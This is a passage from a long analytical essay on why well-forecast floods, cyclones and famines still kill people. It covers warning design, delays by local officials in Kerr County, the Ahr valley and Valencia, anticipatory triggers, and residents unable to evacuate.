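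*The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (2024) compares the plain outline with five versions that show the chance of a tornado. In both experiments, participants who saw the probabilities understood the danger better and trusted the warning more, though colour-coding caused several misunderstandings. Whether they made better decisions about sheltering depended on where the researchers drew the outline. When its edge marked a 10% chance, they made better decisions where the danger was high but worse ones where it was low, and overall they did no better than participants who saw the plain outline. When the edge marked a chance of about 30%, they did better overall.

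A likely reason, based on interviews that accompanied the experiments, is that people with experience of tornadoes would not shelter for a 10% chance, although they would look for more information and pass it on. So showing a probability can discourage people from taking a precaution that the forecaster wants them to take. In Fields's own experiment with 347 people, the plain outline led, on average, to higher estimates of danger and stronger intentions to take protective action than the version with probabilities. The newer design is meant to produce some of that difference, because people far from the tornado had less reason to worry.

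The same thing happens, more worryingly, with rare but severe events. Taylor (2023) found in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* that, among British amber warnings, those for unlikely events with severe impacts led to the least concern, the least trust and the weakest intentions to act. Campers by a river might stay put if they heard that a deadly flood was only 5% likely, so a warning that gives the probability should also remind them how easy it is to move a tent.

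### Who sends the message

Someone can trust a forecast completely and still distrust the person telling them to leave. Lindell and Perry list fairness, lack of bias, willingness to tell the whole story and accuracy as central to trust in a source, and only the last has anything to do with forecasting skill. A better weather model could improve a forecaster's reputation for accuracy without making a mayor seem any fairer. (Whether false alarms damage trust in accuracy is a separate question.)

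IRIDeS's survey on the island of Leyte suggests that trust in a forecaster's accuracy may achieve little. Two thirds of respondents had relied heavily on PAGASA for information about disasters, and only 13.5% had relied on it little, yet most underestimated the typhoon. About half relied heavily on the captains of their barangays, the smallest units of local government. Residents of Tanauan relied on their captains more than residents of the other two towns did. They also tended to underestimate the damage, but about 75% of them evacuated, compared with 65% in Tacloban. A trusted local messenger may get people to leave even if they don't grasp the danger, which would fit Lindell and Perry's observation that people may obey a very credible source without an explanation. But three towns are too few to show this, and people in Tanauan also seem to have made up their minds earlier.

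How people interpret an evacuation order can also depend on what the state has done before or might do next. Four months after Haiyan, researchers interviewed 160 households on the same coast. Almost all knew that the government planned to ban building within 40 metres of the shore, but those inside the zone had little idea where they would go. A family in that position has reason to fear that it won't be allowed back if it leaves. Better surge forecasts would not remove that fear, but a promise that people could return might, if they believed it.

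People can also tell from the language of a message whether its sender had them in mind. The Spanish speakers of Saragosa and the foreign visitors to Khuekkhak could not have judged whether the official forecasts were accurate, because nobody had issued the warnings in a language or on a channel they used.

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments in which 599 residents of China trusted warnings from the government more than warnings from an AI. Trust and the intention to take protective action were higher still when both sources gave the same message. When the two conflicted, people tended to follow the higher-level warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. The results may not apply in places where people trust their government less, but they suggest that an accurate AI forecast would protect more people if a familiar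 authority endorsed it.

### The person who cannot leave

Speight points out that a clear warning is useless to someone who cannot act on it. That applies to anyone with no car, no safe place to go or a disability that keeps them indoors. Lindell and Perry's model places such obstacles after the decision to act. In many disasters, people have wanted to evacuate but had no safe route or destination. Parents may also refuse to leave until they have found their children.

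Haiyan is an even harder case, because some people died after doing what the authorities asked. Ocon and Neussner report that many evacuation centres flooded because officials had chosen them using a map that showed a much smaller surge. Several were single-storey buildings, typically schools, and many of the people sheltering in them died. More persuasive warnings would have sent more people to the same buildings.

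Defenders of the second view can reply that missing information explains part of what looks like an inability to leave. Someone without a car may not know that the town is sending buses, and a message can tell them where the pick-up point is. An earlier message gives a family time to collect its children. Tansakul recommends that the municipality identify households that need extra help and contact them through community leaders or caregivers, so that the warning reaches someone who can help them move.

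The surveys give this reply some support. On Leyte, people most often said they stayed because they thought the wave would not be so large or the house was strong enough. A better warning might have changed both beliefs. In Germany, most respondents took some emergency action in July 2021, but many thought it had achieved little, especially where the water was high or its scale had surprised them. They were willing to act but did not know which action to take.

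However, both surveys questioned only survivors, and people who could not get out were the least likely to survive. The surveys therefore probably overstate the share of failures that better communication could have prevented. A survey about warnings can't establish how many people had no way out, because that depends on roads, shelters, money and health.

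## Third view: authorities receive the forecast and do not act in time

A household usually gets an official warning only after somebody has decided to send one, and few people have the power to order an evacuation. In the Ahr valley, officials told people to leave at 11:09 p.m., hours after forecasters had predicted that the river would rise far above its once-in-a-century level. On the third view, delays like this turn well-forecast hazards into disasters, and they happen because of how institutions work. Nobody may be sure who should act, or the person responsible may be ill, asleep or alone on the night shift. Staff may never have rehearsed their plan. Officials also often run less personal risk by waiting than by acting.

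### The price of a needless evacuation

Suppose clearing a riverside campsite for one night costs 1 unit of money and trouble, and a flood would do 100 units of harm to the people who stayed. The cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents, is 1%, so moving the campers makes sense whenever the chance of a flood is above 1%.

The official who decides whether to evacuate faces different consequences from the campers. If the campers leave and the river stays low, the official has to deal with angry families, a campsite owner who wants compensation and a mocking story in the local paper. In this invented example, that amounts to 10 units of blame. If the official waits and the flood comes, the official's share of the blame is 50, with the rest falling on the forecasters, the campsite owner and the extraordinary weather. With these numbers, evacuating brings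 the official less expected blame only if the chance of a flood is above about 17%. Between 1% and 17%, the campers would be better off leaving, but the official is better off waiting. In the earlier example of thirty valleys, the 3% chance of a flood in any one valley falls in that range.

Few officials make this calculation, but some describe the same worry. ABC News' *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (2026) reported that officials in Kerr County, Texas, said they had been reluctant to "cry wolf" and order evacuations before the flood of July 2025. Elections may also give officials little reason to prepare. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although they estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved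 about $15 in later damage.

An official who waits too long can still face serious consequences, as politicians in Germany and Spain did. But that happens only if the disaster occurs, whereas complaints about a needless evacuation start the next morning.

### Kerr County, 3 and 4 July 2025

The flood that struck central Texas in the early hours of 4 July 2025 killed at least 135 people, 117 of them in Kerr County, where two more people were still missing a year later. The Guadalupe River runs through the county past summer camps, caravan parks and holiday homes, in a region so prone to sudden floods that people call it Flash Flood Alley.

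The formal duty to act was clear enough, as set out in the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026). A county judge, the county's elected head rather than mainly a courtroom judge, directs emergency management outside the cities and may appoint a coordinator to help. Only local officials can order an evacuation. The state can send boats and helicopters, and it invites local emergency managers to planning calls before a storm, but it cannot make them attend.

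Kerr County also had a written plan, signed in 2020. It called for "Increased Readiness" during a flood watch, when conditions favour flooding, and "High Readiness" during a flash flood warning, when flooding is imminent or has begun. At High Readiness, officials might warn the public, evacuate low-lying areas and open shelters. The plan made the sheriff and the Kerrville police chief responsible for evacuations and listed the fire marshal as next in line after the coordinator.

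The table combines the investigators' timeline with a federal review and the testimony that The Texas Tribune (2025) reported from a hearing later that month.

| Time | Forecasters and the river | Local officials |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July, 10 a.m. | | The state holds its planning call. The county coordinator is at home sick, and no one else is known to have joined for Kerr County |
| 1:18 p.m. | The National Weather Service issues a flood watch that includes Kerr County | The coordinator checks his phone at about 2 p.m., sees no sign of elevated risk and goes back to bed |
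| 4 July, 1:14 a.m. | The Weather Service issues a flash flood warning and sends it to mobile phones | The judge, the coordinator and the sheriff are asleep |
| About 3 a.m. | The river reaches flood stage at Hunt | Two dispatchers are taking the first calls about high water |
| 3:39 to 3:43 a.m. | Forecasters ring the coordinator and the sheriff's office and cannot get through | |
| 4:03 a.m. | Forecasters declare a flash flood emergency | |
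| 4:22 a.m. | | A volunteer fire chief requests a county phone alert, and a sergeant approves it a minute later |
| About 5 a.m. | The river at Hunt is close to its peak | The county sends the alert |
| 5:10 a.m. | The gauge at Hunt gives its last reading, 37.5 feet (11.4 metres) | |
| About 5:30 a.m. | | The coordinator's wife wakes him after a call from his counterpart in Kerrville |

The judge, who was at a lake house outside the county, told legislators that he woke at some time between 5 and 6 a.m.

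The Weather Service sent its first phone alert 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage at Hunt, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). The agency's target for flash floods is an average of 65 minutes' warning. The three county officials slept through all 106 minutes, and they would probably still have been asleep if the forecast had given them another hour.

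The forecasts had faults. The flood watch mentioned isolated totals of 5 to 7 inches of rain, but 10 to 15 inches fell over the upper river. People in Kerrville, about 9.5 miles downstream of Hunt, got a phone alert only 26 minutes before the river there reached flood stage. Forecasters had issued a river flood warning for Kerrville two hours earlier, but that type of warning does not set off phones. The South Fork, where the flood began, had no river gauge upstream of Hunt, so forecasters who could not reach anyone in the county had to judge the danger from radar and rain gauges.

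The coordinator, William Thomas, defended himself by comparing the forecasts to earlier ones, and he told legislators that the rain fell in remote areas with few gauges. This defense is fair for the afternoon of 3 July but much less convincing for 1:14 a.m. the next morning, when the warning named Hunt and described life-threatening flooding. Such warnings were also not routine everywhere in the county. The state climatologist found that only two flash flood warnings had covered Camp Mystic, a girls' camp near Hunt, in the summer months between October 2007 and 1 July 2025.

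### One coordinator and two dispatchers

Thomas had asked for 3 July off before he fell ill, so the county knew in advance that he would be away. But the state's liaison officer, who tried to reach him that day, did not know he was off duty and knew of no one covering for him. The county's plan named a successor, but the county had nobody on watch.

By 3:30 a.m. the two dispatchers were handling calls about flooded roads and a family on a roof. The county alert went only to people who had signed up for a service called CodeRED, and the county sent no wireless emergency alerts, which need no sign-up. The CodeRED alert went out about 40 minutes after the sergeant approved it. *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (Satija and Grunau, 2026) gives a slightly different account, in which dispatchers were waiting for a supervisor's approval. On either account, the alert might have taken a minute to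 send, but it went out when the river at Hunt had almost peaked.

The Weather Service was also short of staff. Six of the 27 positions at its local office were vacant, including the warning coordination meteorologist, whose main job is to build working relationships with local officials. The office extended two forecasters' shifts that evening, one until 2 a.m. After that, two lead forecasters worked alone until one called in more staff at about 6:15, an hour after the river at Hunt peaked. Staff told the inspector general that two forecasters were enough and that the vacancies did not affect their work during the flood. The inspector general reported their view without testing it. Leaving the coordination job empty would do most of its harm in the months before a flood. Some Kerr County officials, for example, had no account on the chat service that forecasters use to talk to emergency managers.

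It is hard to say how many people an earlier evacuation order would have saved. Many had already received the 1:14 a.m. alert, and some ignored it. Raymond Howard, a council member in Ingram, told The Texas Tribune that he ignored the first alert because he got such messages from time to time. He checked the radar after the second and left after the third, knocking on neighbours' doors as he went. A county order to leave a particular street might have got him out sooner, but mobile coverage along the river was poor and few people in the caravan parks knew the area.

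### Camp Mystic

Twenty-eight of the dead were at Camp Mystic: 25 campers, two counsellors and the camp's co-executive director, Dick Eastland. The camp was a private business, but its directors were in much the same position as the county's officials. They were responsible for 557 children, had access to the forecasts, and could order everyone to move.

Eastland was awake, and data from his phone show that he checked the radar and his rain gauge repeatedly through the night. At about 2:30 a.m., two counsellors from the cabins nearest the river ran through the storm to tell him that water was coming in. He and his son Edward went to look, concluded that it was running off the hill behind the cabins, and agreed that towels would be enough. Eastland texted his wife that more than four inches of rain had fallen. Eight years earlier, he had sent his family a video in which the river authority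 said that three or four inches at once could be a serious problem.

He began evacuating at about 3 a.m., after the guard at the gate radioed that water was coming through her house. He, his son and the night watchman drove the children out, a few cabins at a time. There was about an inch of water on the road, and the investigators concluded that all the campers could still have walked to higher ground. At least 39 other adults were on that side of the camp, but nobody had given them a job to do in a flood. Nobody used the loudspeakers. Counsellors in the cabins the men reached last kept the children inside, following the camp's one page of emergency instructions.

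The same page had instructions for campers to leave their cabins in a fire but none for a flood, although state rules required a flood procedure. A state inspector visited on 2 July, two days before the flood, and recorded that the camp complied with the rules on emergency plans. The inspectors were trained in sanitation, and their job was to confirm that a plan existed.

ABC13's *State investigators issue final Camp Mystic report detailing cascading failures* (2026) quotes investigator Michael Massengale as saying that the camp's plan "may as well have been no plan at all" when disaster struck. Eastland had not told the staff of any level of rain or water at which everyone should leave. He had to decide at night, with incomplete information, whether each new sign was bad enough to evacuate. A fixed rule, such as walking everyone uphill on any flash flood warning, would have started the evacuation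 at 1:14 a.m. Based on the record since 2007, that rule would have got the children out of bed about once a decade.

The investigators had the benefit of hindsight, and the committees say they are not trying to settle who is legally responsible while lawsuits continue. Texas has since passed laws requiring camps to submit emergency plans for state approval and to install a warning system that works without the internet. With narrow exceptions, camps with cabins in a floodplain can no longer get a licence.

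### The sirens in Comfort

Comfort, a small town further down the Guadalupe in Kendall County, became the hopeful story of the 2025 flood. A state official had told the county's emergency coordinator, Brady Constantine, to be alert for heavy rain overnight and to watch caravan parks and campsites. Constantine monitored the storm until about 2 a.m., set alarms to wake him if the river rose, and went home to sleep. The alarms woke him at about 4 a.m., and the volunteer fire department had a command post running by 4:30.

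KSAT's *Comfort's decision to install sirens credited with saving lives* reports that the county sent its first wireless alert before 5:30 a.m. and at about 8 a.m. ordered people near the river to evacuate. The river at Comfort began to rise just after 9 and crested at 10:45. The fire department sounded its new sirens at 10:52.

If those times are right, the sirens went off seven minutes after the peak. They may have kept people from going back too soon, but they were too late to get residents out. The alerts and the evacuation order, which came about an hour before the water rose, did that. Comfort also had hours more warning than Hunt because it is further down the river. The comparison still supports the third view, because Constantine was watching the same storm as his counterpart in Kerr County and had arranged for something to wake him.

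### The second flood

In July 2026 the Guadalupe flooded again, along with several other Texas rivers. The Weather Service's Jason Runyen told The Texas Tribune (2026) that there had been "no change in how we warn things". But local institutions had changed a good deal.

Kerr County had six new sirens along the river, and three sounded. In June the river authority had opened RiverHub, a public dashboard of rainfall and river levels. Kerrville's mayor, Joe Herring, said crews had used it to plan evacuations and close bridges, and that this had saved lives "without a doubt". The Associated Press found that Kerr County had sent four wireless alerts and Kerrville one. The alerts included an instruction for people along one creek to move to higher ground.

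The death toll was far lower. By 17 July officials had confirmed two deaths, a driver in Uvalde County and a person in a caravan in Kerr County. On 24 July the governor confirmed a third, a driver in Val Verde County, according to Cook's *Gov. Abbott confirms third fatality in July floods* (2026). ABC13's *A third death has been confirmed from catastrophic Texas floods* (2026) reported more than 500 rescues.

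The two floods differed in too many ways to show whether better action by local authorities, with forecasting unchanged, explains the fall in deaths from at least 135 to three. In 2025, 7 to 12 inches of rain fell mostly within three hours on a small area at the head of the South Fork, while people slept. In 2026 the rain came in rounds over several days, often in daylight, and the lulls gave forecasters and officials time to see what the rivers were doing. The heaviest rain in the Kerr County area fell further downstream, and around Hunt the river did not get nearly as high as the year before. There was also no holiday weekend to bring visitors to the riverbank, and the new rules for camps may have left fewer children sleeping beside the water.

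Most of all, people remembered 2025. One resident of Center Point, a community on the river in Kerr County, thought her neighbours took the alerts more seriously this time. The siren, the phone alert and the memory of 2025 all gave people reason to leave, so the death toll can't show which of them led people to do so. A survey that asked residents when they left and why, like the one in Germany after 2021, could begin to separate these effects.

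Comfort is the one place where the second flood was slightly higher than the first, at about 37 feet. *What another Texas flood revealed about the state's warning system* (Mallonee, 2026) includes an account from Paul Welch, who lives in a riverside cabin near the town. He said he had checked the RiverHub dashboard until midnight, found the readings reassuring and gone to bed. Four hours later a neighbour, who had also woken him in 2025, rang to tell him to get out. The river upstream at Center Point had risen 25 feet while he was asleep and no longer checking the dashboard.

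The institutional problems also remained. Two weeks before the flood, Satija and Grunau reported that the rules for sounding the sirens were still a "work in progress", and that the county and the river authority had only just agreed on who would look after which equipment. The county's new coordinator was the only employee listed on his office's website. In Uvalde County, which the flood hit hard, the Associated Press found no wireless alerts from any local agency, although officials there may have used other channels. A resident of Batesville, in Zavala County, learned of the danger from a friend who had to ring five or six times to wake her.

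### The Ahr valley and Valencia

Unlike the officials in Texas, who were asleep, a crisis team in the Ahr valley was at work as the river rose in July 2021. German states leave disaster response to the districts, and in Ahrweiler the elected district administrator, Jürgen Pföhler, had the power to order an evacuation. He had delegated command of the operation to the district's fire and disaster inspector.

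The state's forecasts for the river at Altenahr rose above five metres in the afternoon, fell to about four early in the evening and then climbed towards seven. The dip may help explain why officials hesitated, but even four metres would have been higher than a once-in-a-century flood. The advice to leave came after villages upstream had been under water for hours, and it covered only people within 50 metres of the river.

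Prosecutors in Koblenz investigated Pföhler and a member of the crisis team for negligent homicide, and closed the case in April 2024. They found serious failings in how the district had organised its disaster response, but said they could not prove that better leadership would have saved the people who died. Policy can be judged without the certainty about individual victims that a criminal court needs, and on the evidence an evacuation order at 5 p.m. would very probably have saved some of them. The state's interior minister, Roger Lewentz, resigned in October 2022 after police helicopter videos from the night became public.

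Spain's weather agency issued its highest warning for parts of Valencia province at about 7:30 a.m. on 29 October 2024. The University of Valencia had already cancelled classes for the day. The regional government, which was responsible for civil protection, convened its emergency committee at 5 p.m. and sent an alert to mobile phones at 8:11 p.m. By then floodwater had been pouring through towns south of the city for well over an hour, and many of the roughly 230 people who died in the province were already dead or trapped. The alert told people to avoid travelling, but it did not tell them to go upstairs or stay out of underground garages, where some victims drowned.

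Regional officials blamed the river monitoring agency, which sent them no message about the flow in the Poyo ravine between about 4:15 and 6:45 p.m., while the water was rising violently. Flooding from that ravine caused most of the deaths, and a red rain warning does not show which ravine will flood. But the investigating judge in Catarroja rejected the lack of messages as an excuse. In 2025 she named two former regional officials, Salomé Pradas and Emilio Argüeso, as suspects. She wrote that the alert was late and its content wrong, and that the deaths, unlike the material damage, could have been avoided. Both officials deny wrongdoing. The region's president, Carlos Mazón, who had spent much of that afternoon at a restaurant, announced his resignation in November 2025.

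The university and the regional government had the same forecast. Cancelling a day of classes caused little disruption, and the university had a committee to make that decision the day before. The regional government would have had to stop work and traffic across a province of more than 2.5 million people, and nobody had decided beforehand what level of warning would justify that.

### Eleven months in Somalia

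Donors and aid agencies had most of a year to act before the 2011 famine in southern Somalia, whereas officials facing a flood have hours. From August 2010, FEWS NET, a famine warning network funded by the US government, and a UN food security unit repeatedly warned that drought was pushing the region towards a crisis. In March 2011 they said famine was possible if the spring rains failed. The rains were poor, and the UN declared a famine on 20 July.

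Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated in a 2013 study for the UN's food agency and FEWS NET that the crisis caused about 258,000 deaths beyond normal mortality between October 2010 and April 2012. Roughly half of those deaths came before the declaration, and most of the aid money came after it.

Some of the delay had little to do with reluctance to act on a forecast. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had driven out major aid agencies, and American anti-terrorism law made others fear prosecution if food reached its fighters. But Rob Bailey of Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in *Managing Famine Risk* (2013) that the incentives also favoured delay. A minister who prevents a famine by sending aid early cannot easily show that it would have happened, and has to answer for any money that is lost or diverted.

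The official definition of famine made this worse. Its criteria include at least two deaths per 10,000 people per day, so donors who wait for a declaration respond only when large numbers of people are already dying.

### Flags and megaphones in Bangladesh

Bangladesh is the best evidence that countries can build institutions to act on a forecast. A cyclone in November 1970 killed at least 300,000 people on the country's coast. Soon afterwards the government and the Red Cross set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, which now has about 76,000 volunteers, half of them women.

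When the meteorological department raises a danger signal, the programme's headquarters in Dhaka passes it by radio and phone to coastal offices, which pass it to teams in the villages. Volunteers hoist one, two or three flags as the danger grows, warn people with megaphones and hand-cranked sirens, and finally help them walk to shelters, many of which are schools for the rest of the year. The government's Standing Orders on Disaster lists what each ministry, district and local committee must do at each stage. This arrangement spreads much of the work that Kerr County left to one coordinator across thousands of people who know their tasks and are known to their neighbours.

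Volunteers alone were not enough. The programme was nearly twenty years old when a cyclone killed about 138,000 people in April 1991. Caryn Bern and colleagues surveyed survivors' households for *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991* (1993) and found that about 22% of people who did not reach a concrete or brick building died, while everyone who reached one survived. There were far too few of these buildings. Bangladesh has since built thousands, and Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar strength, killed about 3,400 people in 2007.

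Volunteers and shelters together very probably explain a good part of the fall in deaths, because the fall is so large and the 1991 survey is so clear about what kept people alive. Other factors may also have reduced deaths. Part of Sidr's force fell on a thinly populated mangrove forest, and Bangladesh had become richer, with better embankments, sturdier houses and mobile phones.

Bangladeshi officials also evacuate people for storms that turn out to be mild. In 2013, about a million people moved before Cyclone Mahasen, which weakened before it arrived. The government kept ordering evacuations and moved about 2.4 million people before Cyclone Amphan in 2020. When a storm misses, the evacuation is probably less of a scandal if people expect several a decade than if an official has ordered one for the first time.

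### Deciding before the storm

Aid agencies have tried to build the same habit into their funding. Anticipatory action means releasing aid or protection before a disaster, when a forecast crosses a set threshold. The agencies agree on the threshold, the actions and the money before any disaster threatens, so nobody has to argue about whether to spend when a forecast crosses it. If the disaster then doesn't come, the blame falls on a rule that everyone had accepted.

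Planners usually choose a threshold by running a forecasting model over past years and checking how each candidate would have performed. Suppose a river has had six severe floods in thirty years. The table shows invented results for two possible rules.

| Act when the chance of a severe flood is at least | Times triggered | Floods caught | Floods missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
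| 80% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The lower threshold catches five floods out of six, with two false alarms in thirty years. If acting costs little compared with the harm, the lower threshold is clearly the better rule, but an agency worried about wasting money might still choose the higher one. Agreeing on a trigger in advance therefore doesn't remove the incentive to wait, but it does let people have the argument at a calmer time, when they can see how many floods the higher threshold would miss.

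Some plans use two thresholds to get around the trade-off between acting early and being right. For floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, UN agencies agreed to get ready when a long-range forecast gave more than a 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flow, and to hand out aid when the national five-day forecast put the river well above its danger level. In July 2020 the forecasts crossed both thresholds within about a week, and the UN's emergency fund released $5.2 million. (Whether such payments help people is a separate matter, which researchers have tested in trials.)

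The most basic weakness of triggers is that someone has to be there to carry them out. Kerr County's plan already tied higher states of readiness to a flood watch and a flash flood warning, so the county had a trigger of sorts in 2025. But the plan listed actions that officials "may" take, and nobody was awake to take them. Sirens that sound automatically when a river reaches a set height avoid that problem, and researchers told The Texas Tribune that these sirens can work well in remote places. However, they need gauges far enough upstream, and people indoors in a thunderstorm may not hear them. Visitors from tornado country might respond to a siren by running inside instead of to higher ground.

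A trigger also depends on the accuracy of the forecast. In the Ahr valley, a rule to evacuate when the predicted water level reached five metres would have required officials to act in the afternoon, but might have led them to stand down when the forecast dipped in the evening. Planners can prevent that by ruling that an evacuation, once begun, continues until the danger has passed. Setting a threshold for a kind of flood that nobody has measured is harder. With six floods on record, counting one as a hit instead of a miss changes the apparent hit rate by 17 percentage points, and many small rivers have no record at all.

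People can also treat a threshold as permission to do nothing until the forecast reaches it. Constantine stayed up past midnight in Kendall County because, as the county judge put it, he had an "uneasy feeling", which no formula would have accounted for. Better rules therefore set the latest point when officials must act and leave them free to act sooner.

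## Fourth view: people are warned and cannot act

A timely evacuation order protects only the people who can follow it. In the invented district, 378 people received, understood and believed a warning, but 151 of them stayed in the flood's path because they could not act. People who hold the fourth view think that real disasters trap many more such residents than surveys about warnings suggest, and that these residents tend to be the same kinds of people each time.

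### Hazard times vulnerability

Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues give the theory behind this view in *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, a chapter of their book *At Risk*. They define vulnerability as the characteristics of people and their circumstances that affect how well they can anticipate, withstand and recover from a hazard. Vulnerability depends on wealth, work, age, health, disability, gender, ethnicity, immigration status and whom people know. They write risk as hazard times vulnerability, R = H × V, and call this a pseudo-equation because nobody measures V in units. The multiplication still matters, because there is no disaster if either term is zero.

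Their example is a hillside where heavy rain can wash houses away. Some rich Californians live on such slopes for the view. They can pay for engineering that makes a landslide less likely, they usually have insurance, and they can find somewhere else to live. A poor family in Rio de Janeiro or Caracas lives on one because it is the closest they can live to work, and nearly everything they own is in the house. If both households got the same accurate forecast, the first could drive to a hotel, but the second would be leaving behind its tools, its stock and perhaps its income. Losing them would make it poorer and so more vulnerable to the next storm.

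On this view, a warning helps people most when they already have options. Like Lindell and Perry's model, the theory can fit many different outcomes, so judging whether it explains a particular death toll requires evidence about what kept people from leaving.

### New Orleans without a car

Forecasts of Hurricane Katrina, which struck Louisiana on 29 August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people, were accurate and early. According to the National Weather Service's *Service Assessment*, forecasters predicted about 56 hours ahead that a major hurricane would affect the New Orleans area, and their track errors were smaller than the long-term average. *Katrina*, an account by the Weather Service's parent agency, NOAA, says that the hurricane watch came 44 hours before landfall and the warning 32 hours before, each eight hours earlier than usual.

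The mayor did not order everyone to leave until about twenty hours before landfall, which supports the third view. But more than a quarter of the city's households had no car, and the storm came at the end of the month, when people who live from one cheque to the next have the least cash. The *Survey of Hurricane Katrina Evacuees* (2005), which the health research foundation KFF ran with The Washington Post and Harvard, is based on interviews with 680 randomly chosen adults in Houston's shelters two weeks after the storm. More than half of those who had not left before the storm said they had no car or other way out. The share was probably lower among everyone who stayed, because people in public shelters are mostly people with nowhere better to go.

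In *Hurricane Katrina: Who Stayed and Why?*, Thiede and Brown (2013) used a different survey and asked separately who left before the storm and, among those who stayed, who had been unable to leave and who had chosen not to. Black residents and people with little schooling were the least likely to have left and, if they stayed, the most likely to have been unable to go. The distinction matters because someone who chose to stay might have left after a better warning, but someone without transport needed a lift.

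*Leaving New Orleans*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, reports that within each income group, people who were old, chronically ill or disabled were less likely to leave than those in good health. Leaving can also be fatal, and most of the deaths during the evacuation for Hurricane Ivan in 2004 were among older people who could not bear the heat and stress of day-long traffic jams.

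Telling people without cars where to catch a bus, as defenders of the second view suggest, helps only if the buses run. *Understanding vulnerability to flood-induced disasters*, a 2025 review of research on evacuation, reports that South Florida's limited public transport collapsed after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Some people without cars walked to shelters and others could not leave.

### Following the phones

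More recent studies track mobile phones instead of relying on people's memories. Northeastern University's *Predicting human mobility in response to disaster* describes an analysis of anonymous data from 90 million Americans during six events, including Hurricane Dorian and the 2021 Texas freeze. Movement differed between economic groups, which left poorer people in more danger.

*The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations* (Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues, 2024) uses phone data from eight coastal states between 2018 and 2023 to estimate how much travel cost people would bear to get away from a hurricane, a rough measure of how strongly they responded. Voluntary orders made no detectable difference for any group. Mandatory orders did, and the table shows how much a mandatory order added per person in different neighbourhoods. Each dollar figure is the estimated effect of an order divided by the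 estimated effect of one dollar of travel cost.

| Neighbourhoods, in quarters | Ranked by income | Ranked by share of graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $4.50 | $0.50 |
| Second | $4.50 | $2.90 |
| Third | $5.70 | $7.70 |
| Highest | $5.80 | $8.50 |

Each figure has a standard error of $3 to $4, so the gap by income could easily be chance. The gap by education is harder to dismiss, but the data can't show whether people in less educated neighbourhoods had fewer means of leaving, less trust in the order, or jobs they could not skip. The data also exclude people without smartphones, who are probably among the least able to leave.

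Whether people have somewhere to go depends largely on whom they know. In a survey after Hurricane Bonnie in 1998, which Gellman and colleagues cite, about 70% of evacuees had stayed with friends or family, 16% in a hotel or motel and only 6% in a shelter.

Other surveys show that poor people are not always the ones left behind. *Determinants of Hurricane Evacuation from a Large Representative Sample*, based on a survey of 2,557 Gulf Coast residents in 2017, found that evacuees were more likely to be Hispanic, African American or living in mobile homes. Earlier research on race and income is mixed. After Hurricane Andrew, Hispanic and black residents appeared less likely than white residents to have left, but the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for how much danger each household faced.

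One explanation is that poverty can give people more reason to evacuate while making it harder for them to do so. A family in a mobile home has a strong reason to leave but may have little money to do it. An overall evacuation rate can't separate the two effects, which is why Thiede and Brown's second question is useful.

### The dead of the Ahr valley

Surveys of survivors leave out the people who died. Rhein and Kreibich (2025), in *Causes of the exceptionally high number of fatalities in the Ahr valley*, avoided this gap by reading the prosecutors' files on all 134 people who died in the valley in July 2021.

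Seventy-eight percent of the dead were over 60, and 16% had a recorded disability. Fourteen had cognitive impairments, and Rhein and Kreibich attribute this high number to deaths in a single residential home. Its residents needed someone to move them, and a better-worded warning would not have changed that.

Other deaths are harder to classify. Cellars and campsites are known to be dangerous in a flood, but 37% of the deaths happened on the ground floors of buildings and 18% in the street. (One passage of the study gives the first figure as a share of indoor deaths only.) The water outside was more than two metres deep at 73% of the places the researchers could analyse. Some people on ground floors may have been unable to climb the stairs, while others may not have known that they should. The files don't show how many people each explanation applies to, and the study has no comparison group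 of similar people who survived.

About 75% of the deaths occurred outside the zones that the official map marked as at risk in an extreme flood. The mapmakers had relied on flow records that began in 1947, which left out a flood of similar size in 1804. People outside the zones had little reason to think they were in danger, and officials use such maps to decide whom to evacuate. The forecast a day ahead was also much too low, with a maximum of 5.74 metres at Altenahr, where the river reached about 10.2 metres.

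The study therefore supports all four views to some extent. Several steps failed at once for a 75-year-old asleep on a ground floor outside the mapped zone. A neighbour who knocked at 8 p.m. and helped them upstairs could have made up for most of these failures.

Asking survivors about their difficulties can also mislead. *Inclusive Disaster Relief Lessons learned for People with Disabilities from Hurricane Helene* describes a small survey in North Carolina after the 2024 storm. In it, 22 disabled adults said they had no difficulty evacuating, but 18 of them had never left.

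### Cattle, thieves and a day's wages

Some people could physically leave but would lose too much by going. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters* (Alam, 2026) reports interviews with 362 household heads aged 59 or over on the coast of Bangladesh. During the most recent severe cyclone, 37% had stayed at home, although 94% had confidence in official warnings, up from 54% at the time of the 1991 cyclone.

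About 18% of the sample stayed because they lived in sturdy houses, which may have been sensible. Roughly another one in five households stayed in weaker buildings. People said they could not abandon their animals, which a third of the sample kept as a second source of income. They also feared thieves, lost wages, and falling trees on the way to a shelter. In Maheskhali, 10 of 33 respondents had gone to a shelter and turned back because it was full. Alam did not publish a count for each reason, and the sample was one of convenience, mostly of older men, so the study is better evidence of what holds people back than of how often each reason does.

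Alam argues that for poor families the risk of ruin after a storm can outweigh the risk of dying in it. Suppose that staying through a surge would do 200 units of harm to either of two neighbouring families. Leaving would do 1 unit of harm to the first family, which has a relative inland and no animals, and 10 to the second, which may lose a cow. By the cost-loss ratio, the first family should leave when the chance of a surge exceeds 0.5%, and the second only when it exceeds 5%. If the forecast is 3%, the first family should leave and the second should stay, even though both understand the forecast perfectly. A safe place for the cow would change the second family's decision, but a more accurate forecast might not.

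### Phones, literacy and hot rooms

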